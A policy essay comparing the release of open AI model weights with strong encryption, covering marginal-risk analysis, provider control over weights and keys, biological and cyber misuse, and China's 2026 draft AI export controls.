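A programmer can implement the Advanced Encryption Standard from its published description in a few hundred lines of code. Once the description was public, nobody could keep strong encryption from a criminal with modest skills. But few organisations can afford to develop a leading AI model, so knowing how one works is not enough to build one.

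Open weights also don't give people the means to become leading developers. Astral Codex Ten recalls that people who opposed open AI in 2016 expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a leading developer. Instead, people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one from it. Nobel and colleagues similarly argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned the company's Llama 2 model into Llama 3.

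Criminals get a powerful model only if one of the few developers that build such models publishes it or fails to protect it. A release may therefore give criminals a model they would not otherwise have, even if the developer justifies it by saying they will get the model anyway.

The reply is that one release anywhere makes a model available everywhere, and no single government controls every developer. A US ban on open weights would not have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from releasing its models. If open models stay only a few months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, wrongdoers will soon have abilities similar to those of today's best hosted models. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare. The premise that wrongdoers can get these abilities anyway is roughly true of abilities more than half a year old and false of the newest ones, provided developers keep publishing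 at the same pace.

Forlini reports that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent. This supports Delangue's claim that attackers already have capable agents, but it doesn't rule out that stronger agents would help them more.

### Who bears the cost of a restriction?

When Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain, new customers there could no longer turn it on, but anyone planning a crime could still download other encryption software. This fits the conclusion that restrictions mainly hurt law-abiding people.

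A safeguard on a hosted model works differently while the model can do something that no downloadable model can. Attackers then lose an ability they can't replace, while a penetration tester may be able to regain it through vetting. Once an open model catches up, attackers can switch to it, and the safeguard mostly burdens honest users. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI and crypto czar, said after the Hugging Face break-in that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. His argument is sound for those tasks, but it doesn't justify removing safeguards from abilities that only American models have.

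### Keys and weights

An ordinary email company holds its customers' keys, so it can open one suspect's mail when a court orders it and leave everyone else's closed. Anthropic holds the weights of Mythos, so it can let a vetted penetration tester write exploits with it and refuse a stranger. In both cases the provider can treat users differently without changing the cipher or retraining the model. A provider loses this ability when it adopts end-to-end encryption or publishes its model's weights.

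| | The provider holds it | The users hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | The provider can open a suspect's data, but an intruder or a government might make it open everyone's | The provider can't open anyone's data |
| Weights | The provider can vet users, block requests and close accounts, but it can also cut off a whole country | The provider can't do any of these |

With both strong encryption and open weights, the same change that protects users from the provider also prevents the provider from acting against criminals. Advocates of both think the protection is worth the loss. The analogy works best here, because a company that can cut off a criminal can also mistake someone else for one, and a government can order it to cut off other people.

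Much of the technical case against exceptional access does not carry over. Abelson and colleagues objected that an escrow system would add complexity to secure software and keep keys that should be deleted. A hosted model needs no added access mechanism, and keeping the weights on the provider's computers doesn't weaken anyone's existing encryption. Abelson and colleagues also objected that escrow would create concentrated targets for attackers, and that objection still applies to both the weights and stored customer data.

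A customer's stolen encryption key exposes that customer's data, but any number of criminals can use copies of a model's weights once one copy has been stolen. Publishing weights is also harder to reverse, because a developer can't retrieve them, whereas a messaging company can change its decision about encryption for future messages.

### Where a model differs from a cipher

Encryption mostly conceals what people do, while a model can do things for them. A gang with a capable model may not need to find a hacker, as it would if it had only an encrypted app. Wroe compares publishing such a model to handing out copies of the brains of the last generation's best hackers. Ransomware is a partial exception because it uses strong encryption as a weapon, but the attacker has to break into the victim's computer first, and encryption does not help with that.

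The proposal to punish crimes after the fact is weaker for open model weights than for encryption. Police who can't read a gang's encrypted messages may still catch its members through payments, informants or location data. They would have more trouble if one person abroad could use an open model to run hundreds of attacks at once. Punishment also comes too late when the damage is great enough.

The worst misuse of a model may be far more harmful than the worst misuse of encryption. Encryption can hide a plot, whereas a model might make the plotters better at biology. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth $1 billion a year but also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack costing $2 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, twice the benefit. Yet there would be a 99% chance of no attack in the first ten years, and by then the release would look like an obvious success.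 These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why a good record so far can't settle whether a rare disaster outweighs everyday benefits.

Astral Codex Ten gives the best reason to worry less about open weights. It argues that a small disaster should come before a large one, and that governments will respond by banning open weights. The median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed on Wikipedia is zero, and AI should make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. But the post concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a large disaster might come without a small one first.

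A ban also would not recall the models people had already downloaded. Waiting for a warning makes sense if the really dangerous ability would come only with a later model, which the ban could stop, but not if attackers can add that ability to an earlier model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to better tools.

Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his balance-of-power strategy. Wroe replies that a strategy that needs an exception for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable for cyberattacks either. But the two fields warrant different treatment because developers can filter specialist biology out of a model more successfully than they can filter out exploit-writing, and defenders can patch software much faster than anyone can produce a vaccine. The exemption therefore limits the scope of the encryption argument but doesn't refute it for cybersecurity.

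Defenders also benefit from the two technologies in different ways. When a messaging app adopts end-to-end encryption by default, its customers are protected without doing anything. But when a model finds a software flaw, someone has to write a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Suppose 10,000 hospitals use the same flawed program, and an attacker and a defender find the flaw on the same day. If 60% of the hospitals install the patch within a month, the attacker can then still use one exploit against the other 4,000.

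According to Reuters, Moonshot argues that open weights can help more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. That is plausible for organisations with programmers to spare. But the owners of neglected systems often lack such staff, so they may not use the model even when it is free.

### Marginal risk

A decision about one release should depend on what that release changes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or existing technology such as search engines. It is close to uplift, but it also takes account of defences. The paper's framework asks an analyst to:

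1. specify the threat, including who the attacker is;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
3. assess the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. judge how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not done enough to establish a marginal risk. For example, showing that a model can write a phishing email identifies a threat, but doesn't establish that criminals lacked other ways to write one.

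Suppose the open-weight models people can already download would let a moderately skilled criminal break into 30 of 100 small companies, and a new open-weight model would also let the criminal break into 30. The new model looks dangerous when tested alone, but if the 30 companies are the same, publishing it adds nothing to what the criminal could do. However, models with equal scores may have different strengths. If only 20 companies are in both groups of 30, a criminal using the old and new models could break into 40, so the new one adds 10.

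The choice of baseline can change the answer even more. If the only existing model of equal ability is a hosted one whose safeguards limit the criminal to 6 break-ins, publishing the new model would raise the number to 30. The claim that a model adds no risk because similar models are "already public" therefore depends on whether people can download those models or only use them through a guarded service.

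OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it released gpt-oss, comparing the model with others already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say that this baseline keeps shifting and point out that OpenAI made the judgement without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

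The moving baseline matters because small steps add up. If each of ten releases is only 5% more dangerous than the last, the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the model people started with, although every developer could truthfully say that its own release changed little. Özcan and colleagues propose shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models. A fixed limit would stop the gradual rise, but it would also block a model equivalent to one already free to download, which would do little good. Regulators would have to enforce the limit before the first release that crosses it.

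A 128-bit encryption key is already too long to find by any practical search, so a new app with a 256-bit key gives criminals almost nothing they lacked. The marginal risk of another encrypted app therefore stays near zero, whereas that of the next open model depends on how much better it is than the last.

The same reasoning applies to benefits. A model that matches those already available adds little risk, but it may also add little value, unless it is cheaper, handles more languages or does something else better. A developer who counts only the extra harm from a new release can't fairly credit that release with all the good that open models do.

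### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls that include one narrow restriction on harmful use. According to Reuters, the draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities. The government said such technology could threaten critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

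These two entries control a function without restricting general programming ability. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Fable 5, prohibiting malware and treating the search for vulnerabilities as dual use. If the distinction holds, a Chinese company could sell a coding model abroad but not a specialised system for producing malware.

A general model may perform a banned function even if no one built it for that purpose. Kimi K3.1 Pro could still write exploits after Moonshot removed security material from its extra training. A rule aimed at malware tools can cover a specialised program or the methods behind it, but it may miss a model that writes malware because it is good at writing code.

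Other entries in the draft apply to large models as a whole. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists the tests for large-model technology, which include at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at least 2 trillion weights, or a global top-ten ranking in certain assessments. Like the 40-bit limit in the old American encryption rules, the first two measure size and don't distinguish good uses from bad.

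But the draft leaves open the main ways for a foreign criminal to get a model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already released openly and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) identifies Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 as models above the 2 trillion limit. The exemption would cover Kimi K3's published weights but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article from 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with Chinese state media, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed open releases after registering under the interim rules.

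Exempting published weights adds little marginal risk, because people abroad can already get them. That argument is weaker for easing the licensing of future releases, since the next model may be more capable than anything yet available. Easier licensing fits better with a commercial aim. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, thinks China wants to keep research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes.
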